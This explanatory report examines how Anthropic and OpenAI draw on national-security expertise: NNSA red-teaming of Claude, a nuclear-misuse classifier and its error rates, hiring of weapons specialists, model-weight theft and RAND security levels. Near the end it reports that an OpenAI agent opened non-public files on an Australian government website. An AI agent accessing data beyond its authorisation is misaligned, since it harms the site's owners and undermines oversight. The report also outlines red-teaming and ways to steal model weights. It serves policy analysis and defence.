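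Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, according to Financial Express's report on the prospectus. Trustees may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay can't depend on profits or on what the company does. They are therefore under less financial pressure than outside directors, who will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares each year under a new policy. But Fontaine also runs a think tank that publishes on AI policy, which could create a conflict of interest. Matheny gave up his seat over a similar conflict.

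Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, when two trustees from charitable organisations left (Anthropic). He is a former California Supreme Court judge who had served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and helped lead a task force on nuclear proliferation. The trust therefore had two members with national security experience for about seven months.

In August he resigned to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide (Anthropic). He now reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president (Business Standard), whom he had helped to oversee as a trustee. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but the ban on shares, which is meant to keep trustees independent of the company's success, works less well if they can expect a senior job there afterwards.

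Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust on 21 October (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence and technology, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He can read a technical result himself and also knows how the government uses such results, a combination that Fontaine and most of the council lack. But his field is astrophysics, so he would still need help assessing a virus or a cyberattack.

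The board of directors has less national security experience than the trust. Chris Liddell, who joined in February 2026, was deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and had been finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors (Anthropic, 2026). He has tried to modernise the government's technology, but neither he nor any of the other six directors made a career in defence or intelligence.

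Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, make up the board's safety and risk committee (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Narasimhan's medical training may help with questions about biology. Neither man is an obvious person to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could exploit a new model, so they would have to rely on employees like Chhabra or ask the council. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its equivalent committee.

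## Specialists in nuclear, chemical and explosive weapons

AI companies need weapons specialists to recognise when a model's answer is dangerous. Few former officials can do this, though they can tell a company which agency to call about such an answer. Anthropic has drawn on the US government's nuclear weapons agency since 2024, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to hire their own specialists.

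### Judging a dangerous answer

In May 2025 Anthropic described one threshold for its stricter safeguards as a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only someone who knows where real weapons programmes got stuck can judge whether a model's help is significant. A textbook explanation of nuclear fission doesn't help anyone build a bomb, but a duller-looking answer may help a great deal if it solves a problem on which those programmes failed.

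Test scores also need interpretation. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that month, did clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for real weapons work. Somebody still had to judge how much more the model could help a person with real materials. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them.

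Nuclear weapons knowledge is hard to get mainly because it is secret. Knowledge of chemical weapons and explosives is more often just rare. Some of it is in published research, but few people have worked in the field long enough to know which claims are wrong.

In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named biological attacks as the most worrisome possibility, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Anthropic's nuclear work is still a good case to study, because one government agency holds much of the relevant knowledge and Anthropic has described in some detail how it worked with that agency.

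### The nuclear agency tests Claude

That agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. (It is separate from the National Security Agency, or NSA.) In April 2024 it began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use.

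The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Government staff did the testing because they could compare Claude's answers with what they knew from secret work. Marina Favaro, then Anthropic's national security policy lead, said that the federal government "has unique expertise" for certain risks. Wendin Smith, a senior official at the agency, agreed and called AI "one of those game-changing technologies".

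The agency's work with Anthropic began voluntarily. President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings only in October 2024, six months after the first tests.

Anthropic didn't disclose the findings because they were sensitive. It told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude 3 Sonnet produced any useful information, or even whether the testers were worried.

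### Criteria without secrets

After a year of tests, Anthropic and the agency wanted to catch people trying to misuse Claude, which meant monitoring real conversations. Anthropic's engineers would have to build the monitoring program, but they couldn't be told everything the testers knew.

The agency worked around this by writing a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company's team.

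This is possible because describing a suspicious question can reveal much less than answering it. A museum can tell its guards to watch for visitors who photograph the door hinges without telling the guards what is wrong with the locks. The guards can do their job, but they won't know what to watch for if the museum changes the locks.

The method probably leaves gaps, because the agency has to omit, or describe more vaguely, any indicator that would reveal a secret. The list may be weakest on the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic's engineers would have no way of knowing.

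### How Anthropic built and tested the classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. They needed correctly labeled conversations to test it, but the agency couldn't share secret material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

Anthropic and the agency tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from examples the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

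The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts were harmless, but these three figures are enough to estimate it. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 × *h* = 0.038,

which makes *h* about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

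The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 81 harmless conversations, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms don't happen. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81. The test therefore suggests that the true rate is below roughly 4 per cent.

The detection rate also warrants some caution. Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's indicators and generated the test from the agency's examples, so the test mostly measures whether the classifier recognizes what the agency described. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect a skilled person who hides the purpose of each question. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final test reused prompts that had guided earlier adjustments. If it did, repeating the cycle may have inflated the rate.

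### A million conversations

False alarms matter because dangerous conversations are so rare. Suppose there are a million conversations about nuclear subjects, nearly all of them from students, engineers, patients and people following the news, and only 100 are dangerous. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and miss about five.

If the rate of false alarms is really zero, Anthropic's reviewers have 95 conversations to read, and all of them matter. The table shows what happens if the rate is a little higher.

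| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Dangerous conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3% |

A reviewer spending five minutes on each flag in the last row would need about a year and a half of full-time work to review them all. If Anthropic blocked flagged users automatically instead, it would block nearly 400 innocent people for every dangerous one.

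The 96 per cent accuracy reported in the headlines is little help in judging any of this, because a program that labelled all million conversations harmless would be 99.99 per cent accurate without catching anyone.

The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected this to harmful conversations labelled harmless. If the first description had been right, the million conversations would have produced about 52,000 false alarms.

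By August 2025, Anthropic had deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East had many people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second program that summarises several flagged conversations together, giving enough context to recognise a discussion of current events. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for real traffic, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest.

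The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and hadn't been told about the classifier. This is a fairer test than the one with invented prompts, because the red-teamers weren't writing for the classifier. But they were trying to sound alarming, which someone planning an attack would probably avoid.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could set up similar safeguards with the agency. Seven months later, its own partnership was in doubt because the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military use. An agency spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology.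 The outcome for the nuclear work does not appear to be public.

### Hiring a chemist

Anthropic also wanted weapons specialists on its own staff. According to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), a BBC report in March 2026 drew attention to the company's search for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and to a similar job at OpenAI.

For the role of *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, Anthropic asks for a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. It also wants some knowledge of radiological devices, or "dirty bombs". Experience at a national laboratory or an international inspectorate would help. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000.

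The manager would design tests of what Claude knows and work out how somebody might misuse it. They would read conversations that may break the rules, respond quickly to dangerous ones and help engineers improve the programs that detect such conversations. Anthropic also wants the manager to turn their knowledge into "actionable safety requirements". This is the clearest case so far of a company hiring a security specialist largely to tell its engineers what to build.

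OpenAI's job is rather different, although news reports paired the two. It is titled *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, but the notice is for a research engineer. The person hired would be responsible for the scientific validity of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, including the data, scoring and thresholds, and would write reports that the company's leaders can rely on when deciding about a launch. OpenAI asks for a "red-teaming mindset" and experience in machine learning or another technical field relevant to AI risk, but doesn't require a background in biology, chemistry or weapons.

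OpenAI's job pays $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity, though Axios reported a range $15,000 lower at both ends. Even its lowest salary is higher than the most Anthropic offers a chemist with a doctorate and years in weapons defence. Employers in this market seem to pay more for the ability to build a good test of a model than for knowledge of what the test should contain.

OpenAI is seeking an expert in biological and chemical risks to lead red-teaming and turn the findings into clear outcomes, according to its job listing *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reports that OpenAI has also recruited a threat modeller to identify and forecast the risks of its most advanced models. OpenAI lists that job at $325,000 plus equity.

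By July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, including an analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Some of the other jobs dealt with financial scams and cybercrime. Anthropic may have advertised the nuclear job because it no longer wanted to depend on the government for this expertise, but it may equally have had more conversations to review. In August it added an opening for a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026).

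Specialists have many cases to judge. In September Anthropic said it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the users were scientists, many of their requests would have looked like ordinary science to an engineer.

### Borrowing knowledge or hiring it

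The work with the nuclear agency was slow, taking 16 months from the first tests to the announcement of the classifier. Anthropic released a newer model only two months after the tests began. The delay matters less for the classifier than for the tests, because most signs that a user wants to build a weapon don't depend on which version of Claude they are using.

Hiring isn't quick either. Anthropic had advertised the chemical weapons job by 13 January 2026, and a copy of the notice is dated 28 April, 15 weeks later. The later copy may be for a second vacancy. Even so, few people meet the requirements, and those who do may be unable to leave their current jobs immediately. Once a specialist has joined, however, engineers can get an opinion the same day.

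A company can't match the agency's depth of nuclear knowledge, because the agency can call on whole laboratories of weapons scientists whose knowledge is current. A physicist who leaves one of those laboratories still has to keep its secrets, and so do the two former heads of the agency who advise Anthropic. A chemist can explain much more to her colleagues, because more of what she knows comes from experience rather than from secret documents. But Anthropic wants one manager to cover chemical weapons and explosives and to have some radiological knowledge, and few people can be equally good at all of these.

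The government's testers are more independent in that their careers don't depend on whether Claude goes on sale. But the agency couldn't stop a release, and it didn't publish its findings. Under the government's voluntary testing framework of 2026, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether they took part, according to CBS News. The agency also depends on the president, whose quarrel with Anthropic put the nuclear partnership under review for reasons unrelated to how well the classifier worked.

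If the partnership ended, Anthropic would still have the classifier and the experience of building it, but not most of the reasoning behind the list. It could keep running the classifier but would struggle to improve it as people found new ways to disguise their questions. An employee can revise her own criteria and teach them to her colleagues, but if she resigns, perhaps to join a competitor, the company keeps only the knowledge she has written down or passed on.

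The agency is hard to replace on nuclear weapons, and an in-house specialist is useful mainly for putting its advice into practice. Hiring specialists directly makes more sense for chemical weapons and explosives, where the knowledge is more often rare than secret.

### Dangerous knowledge in private firms

One objection is that a company trying to keep weapons knowledge from its users ends up collecting it. The Jerusalem Post reported warnings, without naming who gave them, that efforts to harden models could expose them to more information about weapons during training and testing, even if their makers instruct them not to use it. It added that some researchers question whether anyone should give such data to AI systems when no international treaty covers their use with these weapons.

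The worry about the models is stronger for training than for testing. Asking a model a question doesn't change its weights, so the model learns nothing from a test unless the company later trains it on the transcript. A classifier can also be a separate program, so training it doesn't have to change the model that answers users. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is riskier, because the company needs examples of such requests, and a detailed request may itself contain sensitive information. The company can leave sensitive details out of the examples, but it needs a specialist to identify them.

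Anthropic has replied that keeping its models from providing harmful information is "central to responsible development". A spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model goes on sale, and that it needs such specific job titles to attract the right candidates. Anthropic has also said that the chemical weapons job is in line with others it has created for sensitive subjects. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its notice, describing the team's work as keeping safeguards on track to deal with extreme threats.

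These replies explain why the companies want specialists, but not how the companies will protect what the specialists know and write. The reason is still a good one, because models learn from huge amounts of published text, some of it about weapons. A company that hired no chemists would still have a model with some knowledge of chemistry, but it would be unable to tell how dangerous the model was. Removing the worst material before training would also require someone who could recognise it.

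The nuclear work answers the objection better than direct hiring does, because the agency kept its secrets and gave Anthropic only a list it had judged safe to share. No outside body judges whether an employee's notes on chemical weapons are safe to share, though she may still have a duty of secrecy to a former employer.

Hiring by AI companies may also worsen the government's shortage of specialists. Few people have this experience, and if companies hire many of them, the agencies they ask for help may have fewer people to offer.

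Specialists inside the companies will produce test questions with correct answers, studies of how somebody might misuse a model, and records of what the model got right. A thief who copied these files could learn which of the model's answers an expert considered dangerous, without needing an expert to identify them.

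## Espionage and the theft of models

Criminals, competitors or foreign intelligence services may try to steal such files or the model itself. Commercial security teams have long experience with criminals and competitors. Intelligence services have more money and time, and most people who know how they work have worked for a government. In 2023 and 2024, several insiders complained that AI companies did not understand this threat. OpenAI, at least, has since looked for people who do, but outsiders can check very little of what has changed.

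### What an intelligence service can do

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, many of which involve no hacking. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an engineer, or send its own candidate to a job interview. It can tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it, so RAND recommends that companies check even their air conditioners. It might also befriend a doctoral student, pay for her conference trips and ask for nothing until she has worked at an AI company for three years.

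According to a 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, Chinese services were very likely targeting American AI laboratories. Thieves may not need sophisticated methods. US prosecutors accused one man of taking Google's AI code to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the man got the code past the company's monitoring by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF.

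A criminal who spends $500,000 on an unknown flaw in a web browser has to earn the money back, while a state keeps a stock of such flaws and reuses them, so each further attack costs it much less.

Corporate security officers learn mainly from attacks that someone discovers. The theft of an AI model can go unnoticed because the company still has the model after a spy copies it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most elaborate state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an officer with twenty years in commercial security may never have knowingly dealt with one. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain tools that states use, or assumed those tools couldn't work.

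Commercial experience is still useful because ordinary attackers can use many of the 38 methods. Only eight were probably feasible for states but not for criminals or disgruntled employees. RAND's experts largely agreed about what the weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states, so its estimates for states are rougher.

One of their disagreements was over how many employees should have access to the weights. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing to help a foreign service. If the service approaches all *n* people with access, the chance that at least one agrees is

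1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 500 people this is about 92 per cent, and with 30 about 14 per cent. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number of people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The calculation overstates the spy's chances, because an employee who refuses may report the approach and end the operation. But she must first recognise it as an approach, and few software engineers have learned how to do that.

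### What insiders told Gladstone AI

The best-known criticism of the companies' security came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies on AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the firm had four people when the State Department commissioned it in November 2022 to report on the risks of advanced AI. (VentureBeat dates the start of the work to October.) The department paid $250,000 (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*).

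Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the resulting report, includes a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

The firm gave its harshest account of security that June, in an interview with The Washington Times (2024). It called various assessments of security issues it had come across "totally untethered to reality". Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, described employees taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. His brother Edouard said that, in one conversation, a laboratory's security official dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared.

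If the story is true, the official was thinking like someone who guards commercial products. A competitor that steals a design usually sells something based on it, so the theft eventually becomes apparent. An intelligence service might secretly use a stolen model to find flaws in American software. The absence of a Chinese copy from public rankings is therefore poor evidence that nobody has stolen a model.

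However, the story reached the newspaper third-hand. An insider told Edouard Harris about a conversation between a worker and the official, and Harris told the reporter. Gladstone refused to say which laboratory had which problem, to protect its sources, so companies cannot rebut particular claims and readers cannot tell whether the coffee shops were a problem at one firm or several. People worried about security were also probably more willing to talk than people who thought it adequate.

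Edouard Harris added that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". This is a much stronger claim than that the work would be easy to steal, and the article gives no evidence for it. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously. It had told members of Congress the year before that it was rethinking what to publish because of China. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. The State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources it might use.

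Gladstone has a financial interest in the subject because it sells advice on it. The firm says it was sceptical of regulation at first but the insiders changed its mind (Gladstone AI). David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, found "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats.

For a follow-up, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the firm interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers and special forces operators. They knew from experience how states carry out break-ins, which most AI researchers do not. The follow-up warns that American data centres depend on Chinese components and that neither the data centres nor the laboratories could keep a state from stealing model weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

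### Aschenbrenner's memo

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff in April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times article. The executives saw no threat to national security, because they knew of no link to a foreign government and thought the hacker was acting alone. OpenAI did not inform the FBI.

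They may have been right about the hacker. But intelligence services sometimes work through people who look like private individuals, and the FBI had a better chance than OpenAI of finding out whether this hacker was one of them. At the time, the company employed very few people who would have known this from their previous jobs.

Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He told Patel that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

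By his account, the leadership was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He says an HR representative told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that such sharing was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning.

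OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. According to CryptoSlate, she said the company had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he arrived.

The two sides may be describing different incidents. The Times took the one Aschenbrenner mentioned to be the breach of early 2023. But he lost his job just before his "cliff", when a new employee's shares begin to vest, usually a year after joining. If his came at one year, he wasn't yet at OpenAI in early 2023, and the breach can't have happened a few weeks after his memo. Either he meant a different incident or somebody has the order of events wrong.

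The reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal is harder to establish because the evidence is inside OpenAI. He says he turned down shares worth close to a million dollars rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement. This suggests that he believes his own account, but not that the account is complete. Patel raised the defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command, but then pointed out that a board needs this kind of information to do its job.

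Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties, had studied economics, mathematics and statistics, and has written that he has no access to classified information about the threat. OpenAI did have a head of security, Matt Knight, who said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

### Do laboratory secrets need state protection?

Soon after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published a series of essays, Situational Awareness, in which he argued that AI companies can't protect their secrets without the government. (He has since built a hedge fund on the essays' thesis, according to Fortune (2025), so he now also has money riding on some of his predictions.)

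He considered the theft of weights separately from the theft of methods. He conceded that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not have helped China much, but argued that stealing a system that could do AI research by itself would help enormously. He expected the defences to take years to build, so he wanted companies to start at once.

He thought the methods needed protecting immediately. He estimated that better algorithms make training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. That compounds to a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four. A country that kept its methods secret for that long would have an advantage equivalent to a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

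He believed companies could stop ordinary economic espionage on their own, as trading firms already do. Some of those firms keep their advantage for decades, even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But he thought only the government had the experience needed to withstand a state's full effort, along with the power to vet employees intensively and imprison those who leak. Researchers would have to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs.

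He answered the objection that this would slow American companies down by arguing that the country would be better off with 90 per cent of the speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and no lead. But a company that slows down alone loses customers, which is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, if theft really would wipe out the lead.

Patel doubted that theft would help China much. He argued that if the next breakthrough is a simple idea, Chinese researchers will probably find it themselves, and if it depends on the intuition of a few gifted people, a thief can't copy it. Aschenbrenner answered that many details fall between those extremes and that even a six-month lead could be decisive.

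There is some evidence for Patel's view. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, but a thief can do it as a customer, so moving researchers into secure rooms would not prevent it.

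Supporters of openness dispute that theft is so dangerous. Meta and others shared their designs freely in 2024, believing that the models of the time posed little danger and that outside engineers would find and fix faults. Even Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if somebody else had her company's latest model. Less than a year later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model would help people build weapons, so her answer about the models of 2024 does not settle the question for later ones.

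The workforce is a harder problem. Federal and California law bar OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," Knight told the Times, while admitting that this brings risks. If the government required a clearance for the work, researchers who couldn't get one would have to leave, and they would take what they knew to their next employers. Going by Katrina Mulligan's estimate of how many are not US persons, that could be half of OpenAI's research team or more.

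Nationality is also a crude guide to who will betray an employer. A researcher whose parents live in China is more exposed to threats against them, but an American with gambling debts may be easier to bribe. If a company treats its Chinese employees as suspects, they may be less willing to report attempts to recruit them as spies.

A more practical idea in Aschenbrenner's essays is to give the key details of each breakthrough only to the few dozen people who need them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this separation the central principle of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on protecting methods. They describe 44 ways to steal a method, some requiring only a glance at a screen or a brief conversation, so computer security alone can't be enough. Their highest levels of protection would restrict travel, remote work and communication, and some measures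 might require government support and years of preparation. They leave each organisation to decide which secrets warrant this protection.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
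|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Insider-threat programme, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
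| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of a model's weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would obstruct legitimate use. The limits do not protect a method that fits into a few lines of code.

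The higher levels also require staff with different experience. At SL3 the security team needs experience with persistent, well-resourced attackers, and at SL4 the people who test the defences need experience dealing with intelligence agencies. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Developers have set themselves lower targets. In 2025 Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities recommended security in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. A year earlier, according to Aschenbrenner, the company had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale.

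Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its standard, which is closest to SL3, expressly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, for example by recruiting insiders. Aschenbrenner was worried about this kind of attacker.

Outsiders can't tell from a company's security target what level it has reached. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, the speaker said that nobody publicly states the laboratories' security level and could give only a personal estimate.

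Work on SL5 has begun outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within one to three months of deciding to do so (*Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*). The first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort. A developer able to reach SL5 that quickly would still need someone who could tell when an intelligence service had made the company a top priority.

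### Learning counterintelligence

US authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report. A company cannot tell from such a general warning which of its employees are targets. The 2026 presidential memorandum goes further by offering companies the National Security Agency's help in vetting employees.

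The same report said OpenAI had tightened security by July 2025. The company had isolated important projects such as o1, so that even conversations about them stayed within the team. It had also introduced fingerprint scans, cut some systems off from outside networks and required approval for internet connections, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A person close to the security team said that the suspected copying by DeepSeek had made OpenAI much more rigorous. Futurism suggested that the company may also have been worried about Meta, which was hiring aggressively at the time; isolating projects is useful against both companies.

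OpenAI has had an insider-risk team since at least 2025. Such a team looks for employees who might leak or steal, for instance by flagging an engineer who downloads far more code than her project requires. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator who knew counterintelligence methods and would work with law enforcement agencies. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which relies on The Information, reports that the company dismissed some of the team the next year. OpenAI confirmed that it had made changes. The dismissals do not necessarily mean that OpenAI cared less about spies, since a company may replace people whose skills no longer fit, but they do show that having such a team one year is weak evidence of its strength the next.

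OpenAI has continued to recruit, advertising in 2026 for engineers with at least five years' experience to write rules that detect insider threats, including new risks inside AI infrastructure. It also wants an analyst with a deep understanding of counterintelligence to protect employees and offices around the world (*Risk Analyst, Corporate Security*, 2026). For its government work, it wants a senior security manager who has recently passed a counterintelligence polygraph, which in practice means somebody from the intelligence agencies or their contractors. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, has the same kind of background.

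The manager's job is mainly to protect the government's secrets, and insider-threat experience is listed only as a plus. The company's own insider-risk staff are responsible for a researcher who has no clearance but can access the weights of an unreleased model. It would be a mistake for the stricter programme to cover only people with clearances, since the most valuable secrets OpenAI holds are its own rather than the government's.

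OpenAI has also advertised for someone to advise on its dealings with the NSA and Cyber Command. The stated subject of those dealings is how well its models perform in cyber tests. The company could also learn something about foreign hackers from them, but the advertisement contains no promise of that.

Training is the cheapest way to spread this knowledge. RAND's SL3 includes security training even for employees without access to the weights, and a programme through which they can report risks. Lessons on how foreign intelligence recruiters behave would reach far more people at OpenAI than a counterintelligence specialist could advise in person. OpenAI's industrial security team is supposed to develop advanced training, but it is unclear from its advertisement whether researchers without clearances would attend.

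Most of this evidence comes from the companies or from people close to them. The information about Anthropic's controls comes from its own announcement, the job advertisements show which roles OpenAI wanted to fill, and the account of OpenAI's tighter security rests partly on an unnamed source. OpenAI's confirmation of the changes to its insider-risk team is firmer evidence, but it does not show how well the team works.

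For a proper check, RAND's SL3 calls for a company to give an elite outside team substantial funding and access to its designs and code, and to have the team test its defences, including against disloyal employees. The company would have to withhold the details, because a foreign intelligence service would read them too, but even a one-line verdict from the team would be better evidence than a list of controls.

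## Two tests in 2026: the Pentagon's contract terms and OpenAI's late report to Australia

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each fell out with a government, although both already employed former government officials. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from defence work after the company refused to lift two limits on the military's use of Claude. Australia learned from an email in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government website in June.

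### Two limits on Claude

Much of what is known about Anthropic's dispute comes from its lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes emails, meetings and memos that are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The rules for these models, which were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

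The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, did business with Anthropic on these terms for some time. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans, which existed only in the contract.

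In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the bans and exchanged draft contract language by email from December to March. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left Michael little room to compromise.

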